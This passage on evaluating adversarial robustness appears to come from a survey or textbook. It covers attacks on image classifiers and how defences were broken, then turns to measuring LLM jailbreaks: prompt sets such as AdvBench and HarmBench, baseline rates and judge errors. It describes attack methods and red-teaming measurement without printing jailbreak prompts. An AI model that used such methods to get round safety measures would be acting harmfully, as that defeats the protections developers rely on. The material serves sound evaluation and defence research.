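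In a targeted attack, the evaluator also has to choose the target class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish three ways to do this. In the average case, the evaluator picks a wrong class at random. In the best case, the evaluator tries every wrong class as the target and reports the result for the easiest one, and in the worst case the result for the hardest one. "Best" means best for the attacker, so their best case corresponds to the per-example worst case for a defence that claims to prevent all errors.

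They compared the three rules on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using undefended networks. An attack succeeded if it reached the target class with a change of any size. The table gives success rates for the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version.

| Dataset and attack | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step | 100% | 42% | 0% |
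| MNIST, many steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, many steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The one-step attack on MNIST could appear perfect or useless, depending on how successes were counted. The multi-step attack always succeeded, but it needed an average L∞ change of 0.26 for the hardest target class and 0.14 for the easiest. If the maximum change had been fixed between those values, its success rate would also have depended on the target class.

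On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 random classes per image, so the remaining classes may have included an easier or harder one. They also used only images that the model classified correctly. Otherwise the easiest class would often have been the one the model already predicted, and the attack would have succeeded without changing the image.

Targeting each wrong class in turn often works better than an untargeted attack, although the untargeted attack is easier in principle because any wrong answer will do. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD with five untargeted runs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 networks, in one case 35.93%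 instead of 48.41%. The extra runs may account for some of the difference. On MNIST, the untargeted runs usually did better.

### A claim of 52.4% that fell to 7.4%

A low success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. For example, Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for their network, but it was 18.50% under AutoAttack. It fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one.

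Square Attack's result had been a warning sign. It lowered the network's accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks had finished, although an attacker who knows the whole model should do at least as well as one who sees only its scores. This usually means that the defence is hiding useful gradients. AutoAttack therefore now prints a warning, added by Croce and colleagues, if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. At the time, the network of Xiao and colleagues was the only one on the leaderboard flagged in this way.

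The same sign is common on MNIST, although RobustBench has no leaderboard for that dataset. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack by at least 0.6 points on eight of nine MNIST networks and tied on the ninth. This fits the earlier finding that trained MNIST networks can contain thresholds that block gradients.

### Checks on reported numbers

Readers can often detect a weak attack without running any code. The table lists checks that follow from the logic of an attack, with examples of evaluations that failed them or gave reason to try them.

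| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| A larger budget must not lower the success rate. | On DEEPSEC, an MNIST attacker succeeded less often with an L∞ budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. |
| Without a budget, success must reach 100%. | A defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can already turn every image grey. |
| Doubling the number of steps must not raise the success rate. | A defence that combines several different networks faced attacks of only ten steps. |
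| Attacks that use gradients should beat those that do not. | Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks on the network of Xiao and colleagues. |
| A random starting point should not make an attack weaker. | On the defence with several networks, projected gradient descent did worse than a nearly identical attack that starts from the original image. |

Success should rise with the budget because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If an attack finds an adversarial example at 0.2 but misses it at 0.6, the evaluator can count the example found at 0.2 as a success at both budgets. This removes small reversals due to chance, but a large reversal still shows that the search is failing. Plotting accuracy over many budgets makes such problems easier to see.

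The check on steps tests whether the attack has converged. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though the attack on one defence needed a million. Gradient-free attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. If doubling the steps raises the success rate, the evaluator should keep adding steps until the rate levels off.

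Running many attacks does not replace these checks. The original evaluation of the defence with several networks used many attacks, but three of the main ones were close variants of projected gradient descent. If one variant fails on an image, the others will probably fail too, so they add little to the per-example worst case.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

By 2020, nearly all new papers on defences included an attack adapted to the defence, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these attacks were good enough. They attacked 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and found all of them much less robust than claimed. The table gives four examples, the first three for CIFAR-10 and the last for MNIST.

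| Defence | Claim | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% robust accuracy | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% robust accuracy | under 5% |
| *The Odds are Odd*, a detector | 71.4% of attacks detected | none detected |
| Sparse Fourier transform | over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels | a median of 14.8 changed pixels was enough |

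In the first defence, by Xiao and colleagues, each layer of the network keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at one point is useless a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Accuracy under their attack was 0.16%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves on its own, so adding the defence made the network less robust.

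Counting successes across several runs can substantially lower a defence's measured accuracy, as the attack on error-correcting codes shows. This defence trains several networks, each of which predicts one digit of a binary code for the class. Its final calculation was numerically unstable and disrupted the gradients. Removing the unstable steps and changing the loss reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20%. Tramèr and colleagues then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran each attack from five starting points and accepted an adversarial example from any step, not only the last. These 45 runs per image brought accuracy below 5%.

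*The Odds are Odd* adds random noise to an input and rejects it if the class scores shift in an unusual way. Ordinary attacks produce inputs that are either too close to the boundary between two classes or classified with too much confidence, so the detector catches many of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a change that gave the input almost the same scores as a genuine picture of another class, and made the match hold under noise. The final attack always fooled the classifier and never triggered the detector. The team had found no clear warning signs in the original evaluation, partly because it reported few numbers beyond the detection rates.

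The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all 13 failed does not measure how often defences fail in general. But they were chosen before the results were known, and they had passed review at competitive conferences. The new attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, so a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack cannot replace an adaptive attack.

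### Planting a known adversarial example

Breaking a defence proves that its evaluation was too weak, but it can take a lot of work. Zimmermann and colleagues devised an easier way to test the attack used in the evaluation. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack can find it.

They keep every layer of the network except the last. Around one test image, they draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and at least one point exactly at its edge. Then they train a new last layer to assign one label to the image and the inner points and another to the edge points. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each edge point is a known adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and gets a different label from the image. Otherwise, they skip the image.

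The evaluators repeat this for many test images. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of them. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack has steps. If the random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative. Adding inner points makes the test harder, and adding edge points makes it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search.

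A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example gets past the detector. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

The test would have flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences, including two that nobody had yet broken. One was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack on it found the planted example only 4% of the time, and the evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other was the detector described earlier, whose evaluation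 had targeted only the classifier. The original attack on it scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one.

One of the two missed evaluations used predicted labels instead of true ones, a mistake that lies outside the attack. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make it harder.

All 13 evaluations were flawed, so the result measures how often the test catches a weak attack, not how often it wrongly flags a good one. The test could flag a good attack if it is too hard, since the planted example may be harder to find than a natural one. An attack that passes may still be weak, because it may find planted examples but miss those in the original network. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted, which suggests that even stronger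 attacks exist.

### Re-evaluations since then

Later re-evaluations have found the same kinds of error. The defence that Carlini broke in 2024 by changing one line of code had also passed review at a leading conference. Adaptive attacks showed that AutoAttack had also overestimated the robustness of the two MeanSparse networks, but only by two or three points. These drops are small compared with those of 2020, partly because both networks also rely on adversarial training.

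## Reporting distance, curves and query counts

Suppose two classifiers both have a robust accuracy of 50% at a budget of 8/255. An attacker may need nearly the full budget to break the other half of the images on the first classifier, but only 1/255 on the second. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by recording the smallest change to each input that makes the model misclassify it.

### From distances to a curve

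Minimum-distance attacks, such as DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, search for the smallest change directly. Write dᵢ for the distance from input i to the closest adversarial example that the attack finds. If the model is already wrong on the unaltered input, dᵢ is 0. If the attack finds nothing, dᵢ is infinite. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of inputs with a distance larger than that budget:

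$$R_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{|\{i : d_i > \varepsilon\}|}{n}$$

Sorting the distances gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. If five images have distances of 0, 2, 3, 5 and 9 (in units of 1/255), robust accuracy starts at 80% and drops to 60% at a budget of 2, 40% at 3, 20% at 5 and 0% at 9.

For attacks with no limit on the change, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead of the success rate, which should always be 100%. The median is the budget at which the attack has broken half the inputs. The mean equals the area under the curve, here 19/5 = 3.8. Like robust accuracy after an attack, both figures are upper bounds.

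Evaluators need several runs of a fixed-budget attack, such as projected gradient descent, to find the smallest distance at which it succeeds. They could run it at every budget on the curve, but a binary search for each input takes fewer runs. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) use ten runs per image in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks. For L∞, they start at 1/255 and double the budget after each failure or halve it after each success. Once they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds, they keep testing the midpoint.

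For example, suppose an image can be misclassified once the budget reaches 5.3/255. The attack fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. The other six runs test 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, and the last of these is the smallest budget that succeeds. If the attack misses an adversarial example in one run, the search moves up and may overestimate the distance. The runs are also short, so the curve may be higher than a stronger attack would give at the same budget, and evaluators should still run their strongest attacks at the main budget.

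### Defences that swap ranks

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing results at single budgets with such curves. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) used them in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* to compare small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The table lists the networks' robust accuracies under L∞ attacks, converted from the error rates in that paper.

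| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin maximisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin maximisation for several distances | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four defences, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. A paper that reported results at only one of these budgets could therefore recommend or reject it, depending on the budget chosen.

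Dong and colleagues found a similar reversal between two larger CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with a variant called TRADES. Under white-box attacks, the TRADES network was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. This matters less in practice, because 0.15 is nearly five times the usual budget of 8/255.

In their results, the ranking of two defences also reverses much closer to the usual budget. Under a transfer attack at 8/255 (about 0.031), a defence that combines several networks kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for standard adversarial training. But its median distance was smaller, 0.051 against 0.056. At a budget of 0.053, its accuracy must therefore be below 50%, while the adversarially trained network's is still above 50%.

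Adding a few more budgets does not rule out such reversals. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. In their construction, one class is on the left of a line and the other is on the right, with a wide gap between them. One classifier draws its boundary close to the left group and the other close to the right group, so small changes can break the first classifier only on the left group and the second only on the right. The distances between the points and the nearby boundary can be chosen to make the two curves cross any number of times.

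Real curves probably cross less often, but many papers report too little for readers to check. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported a single budget, five reported several and five covered the full range.

A curve can also show that a defence fits its training budget too closely. For networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.1, Risse and colleagues found that the curve's slope changed at about 0.1. Training may have pushed the decision boundaries only just past that distance.

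Some parts of a curve matter more than others. In samples of about 10,000 images, the closest pair with different labels had an L∞ distance of 0.88 in MNIST, 0.27 in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs. An attacker allowed to move each image half that distance can turn both into the same midpoint, so no classifier can be right on both. This happens at 0.44 for MNIST and 0.035 for the traffic signs, so the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is far too large for the traffic signs.

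### Averages over successes only

Some papers report the mean distance only for the inputs on which the attack succeeded, which can make a weaker attack look better. Suppose ten inputs need changes of size 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Attack A breaks the nearest nine and attack B the nearest six, and each finds the smallest possible change whenever it succeeds.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
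| Mean distance over successes | 5 | 3.5 |
| Median distance, failures counted as infinite | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Success rate at a budget of 6 | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate at a budget of 9 | 90% | 60% |

Attack B never finds a smaller change than attack A, but its mean is lower because it excludes B's failures on the three difficult inputs that raise A's mean. Counting failures as infinite removes this advantage, but the medians are equal because both attacks break the nearest six inputs. Only the curve shows that the attacks are equally good up to a budget of 6 and that A is better beyond it.

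The same error can make a strong defence look weak. If one attack produced column A against one defence and column B against another, the second defence would have the smaller mean distance even though it resisted the attack on more inputs.

### Counting queries

Each query, or input submitted to the model, often costs a black-box attacker money or takes time. Researchers therefore report how many queries an attack needs, often as the mean over successful attacks. This mean depends heavily on the query limit. If an attack needs 100, 200, 300 and 9,000 queries for four images, its mean is 2,400 with a limit of 10,000. With a limit of 1,000, the mean drops to 200 because the attack fails on the fourth image.

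Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) published a table in *Prior Convictions* with enough information to correct for this. They attacked an undefended ImageNet network under an L∞ budget, with a limit of 10,000 queries. NES, an earlier method, estimates the gradient by querying random variations of the image. Their first method, Bandits-T, also reuses information from previous steps. Bandits-TD adds the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. The last column here is a new calculation that counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

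| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries over successes | Mean queries on images NES solved | Mean with failures charged 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| Bandits-T | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,734 |
| Bandits-TD | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,526 |

Bandits-T looks slightly less efficient than NES when queries are averaged over each attack's successes. But it fails about half as often, and it needs 30% fewer queries on the images that NES solved. If Bandits-T solved all of those images, the extra ones it solved took about 5,900 queries on average, which raised its overall mean above that of NES.

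Comparing attacks only on images they all solved is fairer, as *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) also argues, but the weakest attack then determines which images count. In that paper's test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, NES solved only 29.5% of the images, so the comparison covers at most that share, probably the easiest images. The paper also reports median queries of 900 for NES, 459 for Bandits and 356 for its own attack. These must be medians over successes, because each attack failed on more than half of the images, which would put its median over all images above the 20,000-query limit.

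Counting each failed attack as if it used the full query limit keeps every image in the average, but the average still depends on the limit. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) use this convention in *STROKE* to compare their attack, which draws small strokes on an image, with IMPACT, which adds irregular patches. On one network, with about 2% of the image covered and a limit of 5,000 queries, STROKE averaged 700 queries and IMPACT 676. Raising the limit to 10,000 reversed the order, with STROKE averaging 796 and IMPACT 1,044.

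IMPACT's average rose by 368 queries, which is more than is possible under this convention. Raising the limit by 5,000 can add at most 5,000 queries for each image still unsolved at the old limit. IMPACT had failed on 5.8% of the images, so its average could rise by at most 290. The two averages must therefore come from different runs or different ways of counting. When Gupta and colleagues reran IMPACT under matched conditions with a limit of 10,000, it averaged 839 queries, still more than STROKE.

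A better way to report the results is to plot the share of all attacked images that the attack has solved after q queries:

$$S(q) = \frac{|\{i : q_i \le q\}|}{n}$$

Here qᵢ is the number of queries that the attack needs for image i, or infinity if it fails, and n is the number of attacked images. Readers can then choose the query limit that suits their threat model. *GRAPE* (2026), which proposes a query-efficient search method, justifies reporting success curves by noting that time or the price of queries may limit a real attacker's budget. These curves can cross too. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), one version of the attack is faster at first but ends with a lower success rate than the other.

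Papers also have to state the perturbation budget. The attack in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* averaged 2,141 queries over its successful attempts on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 0.01, but 722 with a budget of 0.05. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a large benchmark of black-box attacks, examines the two budgets separately.

A defence that withstands many queries may still be weak. Dong and colleagues tested one that adds random noise inside the network. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it kept 79.7% accuracy against NES with up to 20,000 queries, but only 23.5% against a white-box attack. NES probably did worse because the defence's random outputs spoiled its gradient estimates.

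A limit on the number of steps is hard to justify for white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues wanted to compare attacks across all perturbation budgets while giving each attack the same amount of computation. They tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of those implementations on four ImageNet networks. The paper reports a total of 815 experiments, but these figures give 650 (102 × 5 + 35 × 4).

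The benchmark limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the answer, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. After the limit, it returns correct answers and zero gradients, so the attack can keep running but makes no progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found, because some implementations return only the last one.

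For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. Together these distances form the best known curve, R\*. With C for clean accuracy and ε₀ for the smallest budget at which R\* reaches zero, the score of attack a on one network is

$$\xi_a = \frac{C\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} R_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{C\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} R^*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

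Cε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. The score is therefore the area the attack removes, divided by the area the best known results remove. Cinà and colleagues call this score local optimality and its average over several networks global optimality.

In the example with ten inputs, suppose a third attack breaks all of them at the smallest possible distances. Then ε₀ is 10 and the area under the best curve is 5.5. The area for attack B is 6.1, so its score is (10 − 6.1)/(10 − 5.5) = 87%. Attack A scores 100% even though it misses the last input, because the calculation stops at exactly the distance where that input would break. The benchmark also reports the success rate, which is 90% for attack A.

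The table gives the highest global scores on CIFAR-10.

| Distance | Attack | Global optimality |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% |
| L2 | DDN, level with Auto-PGD | 92.9% |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% |

No attack reached 100% for any distance, so even the best ones missed some closer adversarial examples that others found.

Differences between implementations of the same attack were often much larger than differences between the leading attacks. For L1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART restarts the attack five times by default instead of once, which uses up the passes before the search can reach smaller budgets. For L∞ on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy by default, while the library used a loss based on differences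 between logits.

A low score can therefore reflect a poor default setting rather than a poor attack. The limit of 2,000 passes also favours attacks that work quickly, and it is far below the number AutoAttack can use on an image. The scores are also relative to the attacks tested so far. If a new attack finds closer adversarial examples, the scores of existing attacks can fall even though their results have not changed.

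### What to release

Readers can recompute most of these measures if the evaluators publish one row per input. The following rows are invented examples for a minimum-distance attack and a separate query-limited attack.

| Image | True label | Answer before attack | Smallest distance found | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3f9a… | cat | cat | 5.3/255 | 412 |
| b07c… | ship | ship | none up to 32/255 | none within 10,000 |
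| e51d… | deer | horse | 0 | 0 |

Anyone with such a file can calculate clean accuracy, robust accuracy at any budget up to the largest one tested, and the success rate for any number of queries up to the limit. They can also find the worst case for each example if there is a file for each attack, or compare two models on the same images if there is a file for each model.

AttackBench stores its results in a similar form. It identifies each image by a hash, a short code calculated from the pixel values, so researchers can match results without redistributing the images. When someone submits a new attack, the benchmark can update every score without rerunning the old attacks. The hash changes if any pixel value changes, so evaluators also have to specify how they resized and cropped the images.

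The reported attack settings should include the distance, the number of steps and restarts, the step size, the loss, the query limit, the random seeds and the software versions. Carlini and colleagues add that evaluators should explain how they chose the settings, so that readers can judge how well the attack fits the defence.

They also ask for the full source code and the exact trained model used in the evaluation, because a retrained copy may give different results. A simple script should run the complete defence on a single input. If evaluators publish the altered inputs, or just the alterations, readers can confirm each successful attack on a deterministic model with one forward pass, but they can't confirm failed attacks this way. When some of the same researchers re-examined a group of defences in 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating their security.

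## Language models: prompt sets and the judging of success

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so evaluators can check its answer against a true label, but a language model writes free text, and the right response to a harmful request is usually some form of refusal. Evaluators start with a list of harmful requests in their plain form, called base prompts. An attack then rewords the request, adds text around it or changes the model's settings. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether the answer is harmful enough to count as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of base prompts on which the attack succeeds.

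Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that image researchers can describe how hard a model is to break with a perturbation budget such as 8/255, but that prompts have no accepted equivalent measure of distance. An attacker can replace every word of a request and still ask for the same thing. Researchers therefore rank language models by how often a chosen set of attacks breaks them, or by how many attempts the attacks need. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either with the same resources or at the same success rate.

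Minor software choices can also change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 prompts and several reasonable set-ups. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request.

People can disagree about the right response to a prompt, because developers have different rules and countries have different laws. For example, the prompt set AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal in only some places. Beyer and colleagues suggest using only requests that most developers would want their models to refuse.

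### The main prompt sets

Language models wrote some of the prompts in AdvBench. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 papers on jailbreaks. At least 23 of them used AdvBench, and nine of those used only 50 to 100 of its prompts.

Researchers designed later sets to fix its weaknesses. According to *TwinBreak* (2025), HarmBench improved the prompts and removed redundant ones, and StrongREJECT addressed repetition and questions that no model could answer. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic, so evaluators can also check for unnecessary refusals.

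Three newer sets reuse older material. Huang and colleagues selected 200 of the 1,823 questions in six earlier sets and reworded most of the 200. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) introduces ReliableBench, which contains 41 HarmBench requests that automated judges assess relatively well. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, takes 200 questions from four sources on laboratory work, biology and chemistry.

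The last column of the table gives the 95% margin of error at a success rate of 50%, assuming that the prompts are independent.

| Set | Harmful prompts | Origin | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | partly written by language models | ±4.3 points |
| HarmBench | 400 | designed to improve on AdvBench | ±4.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | based on rules shared by several developers | ±5.5 |
| GuidedBench | 200 | selected from six older sets | ±6.9 |
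| *FUSE* | 200 | selected from four scientific question sets | ±6.9 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | new requests and some from older sets | ±9.8 |
| ReliableBench | 41 | selected from HarmBench | ±15.3 |

Papers that name the same prompt set may not use the same prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives HarmBench's size as 400, while *TwinBreak* gives it as 200, probably because *TwinBreak* counts only part of the set. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 prompts, often without explaining how the researchers chose them. They propose that each new set come with a small fixed subset for development, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

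Public prompt sets can be too small to support even prominent comparisons between models. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the model o1 was better than its competitors both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a chart. On StrongREJECT, o1 responded correctly to 274 of 313 harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 247, a significant difference (z ≈ 2.9). On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that can sound harmful, o1 responded correctly to 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 222, which is not a significant difference (z ≈ 1.5). Guan and colleagues also had larger internal tests, and Beyer and colleagues consider Guan et al.'s overall conclusion sound.

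Results on different sets are not fully independent evidence either, because the sets overlap. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) trained models on 250 AdvBench requests. Before testing, it checked those requests against HarmBench and found no duplicate prompts but some related intentions. A defence trained on one set may therefore be tested on much the same requests in the other, worded differently.

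Public prompts may also have ended up in a defence's training data. Young tested prompt-screening models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The best model overall fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while another lost only 6.5 points. Training on public prompts could explain the large drop, but many of the new prompts were disguised as business or research requests, so they may simply have been harder.

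### Near-duplicate prompts

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity of prompts within AdvBench and within HarmBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench prompts were near-identical to another prompt in the set. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85. There is no agreed threshold for a duplicate, but the comparison with maths problems shows that AdvBench is unusually repetitive. Practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also complain that AdvBench and another set, BeaverTails, are repetitive.

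A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse a near-copy. Suppose AdvBench consisted of groups of five similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group. The formula for grouped inputs gives an effective sample size of 520/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 173. The margin of error at a 50% success rate would be 7.4 percentage points instead of 4.3.

*FUSE* applies a simpler correction to its own 200 questions. One source contributed 66 questions that form only 28 distinct groups, so 38 questions are redundant and 162 remain. *FUSE* concludes that an interval based on 200 independent questions is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) ≈ 1.11.

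This factor is right if evaluators keep one question from each group. If they keep all 200, the correction may need to be larger, because a group of twelve similar questions counts twelve times in the average. In the extreme case where all the questions in a group always have the same result, the effective sample size for groups of size m₁, m₂, … is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_g m_g^2}$$

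For the group sizes *FUSE* lists, this is 40,000/486 ≈ 82, and the interval should be 1.56 times as wide. The right factor depends on how closely results agree within groups, which evaluators can estimate from the per-question results.

### Prompts that a model answers without an attack

A base prompt that a model answers without an attack is like an image that a classifier gets wrong before an attack. Suppose a model answers 60 of 200 base prompts without an attack, and answers those 60 plus another 60 under attack. The unfiltered ASR is 120 of 200, or 60%. Among the 140 prompts that the model first refused, the attack succeeded on 60, or 43%.

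Evaluators should publish the baseline rate, which is the share of prompts the model answers without an attack, just as they should publish clean error for image classifiers. The baseline should allow as many attempts per prompt as the attack does, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeated sampling alone can raise success sharply.

A high baseline success rate may mean that the model is unsafe or that the prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. There are ten prompts for each of 16 categories, which are based on the usage policies of major AI companies. The reported baseline success rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories.

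Many of these prompts did not ask for anything the policies prohibit. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues also compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and clearly be allowed for two.

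Several of the political prompts were questions about whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, and lacked the details it would need. Llama 3's response was sometimes a request for more information. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading because the prompts did not measure violations of the ban.

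Such prompts also distort comparisons between categories. A model may seem more vulnerable on adult content than on crime only because the adult-content prompts are milder.

Removing every prompt that a model answers would take out the harmless prompts, but it would also hide real failures. Huang and colleagues report that Mixtral-8x7B failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench in early tests, and they left it out of their study because of its weak safety. Leaving it out is reasonable when comparing attacks, but in an evaluation of Mixtral's safety, those answers would be an important part of the result.

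GuidedBench has a similar filter. Its core set has 180 questions on topics where all the tested models refuse without an attack, and the other 20 cover topics where only some of them do. Huang and colleagues also excluded vague questions and questions whose answers could equally serve a lawful purpose. Like a common filter for image classifiers, the refusal filter makes attacks easier to compare but leaves out requests on which a model fails without an attack.

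Evaluators of a defence should read the prompts and remove harmless ones before testing any model. Harmful prompts should stay in the main result even if the model answers them without an attack.

### How judge errors change the success rate

Judges make two kinds of error: they miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these errors affect the ASR when there is one answer per prompt:

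$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

𝔼(ASR) is the success rate the judge would report on average. The true success rate, α, is the probability that an answer meets the definition of harm. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags.

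In their example, two equally safe systems, A and B, each have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different errors on each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

For system A, the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. For system B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%. System B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge is more likely to flag its answers.

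In practice, the choice of judge may change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that judged the same attack in two ways. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

If evaluators know both error rates for a system, they can estimate the true success rate by rearranging the formula:

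$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This gives 50% for both systems in the example. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. With a difference of 0.6, the margin of error grows by two thirds even if the error rates are known exactly.

False positives matter most for strong defences. Suppose only 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The expected reported attack success rate is then 5.85%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false positives.

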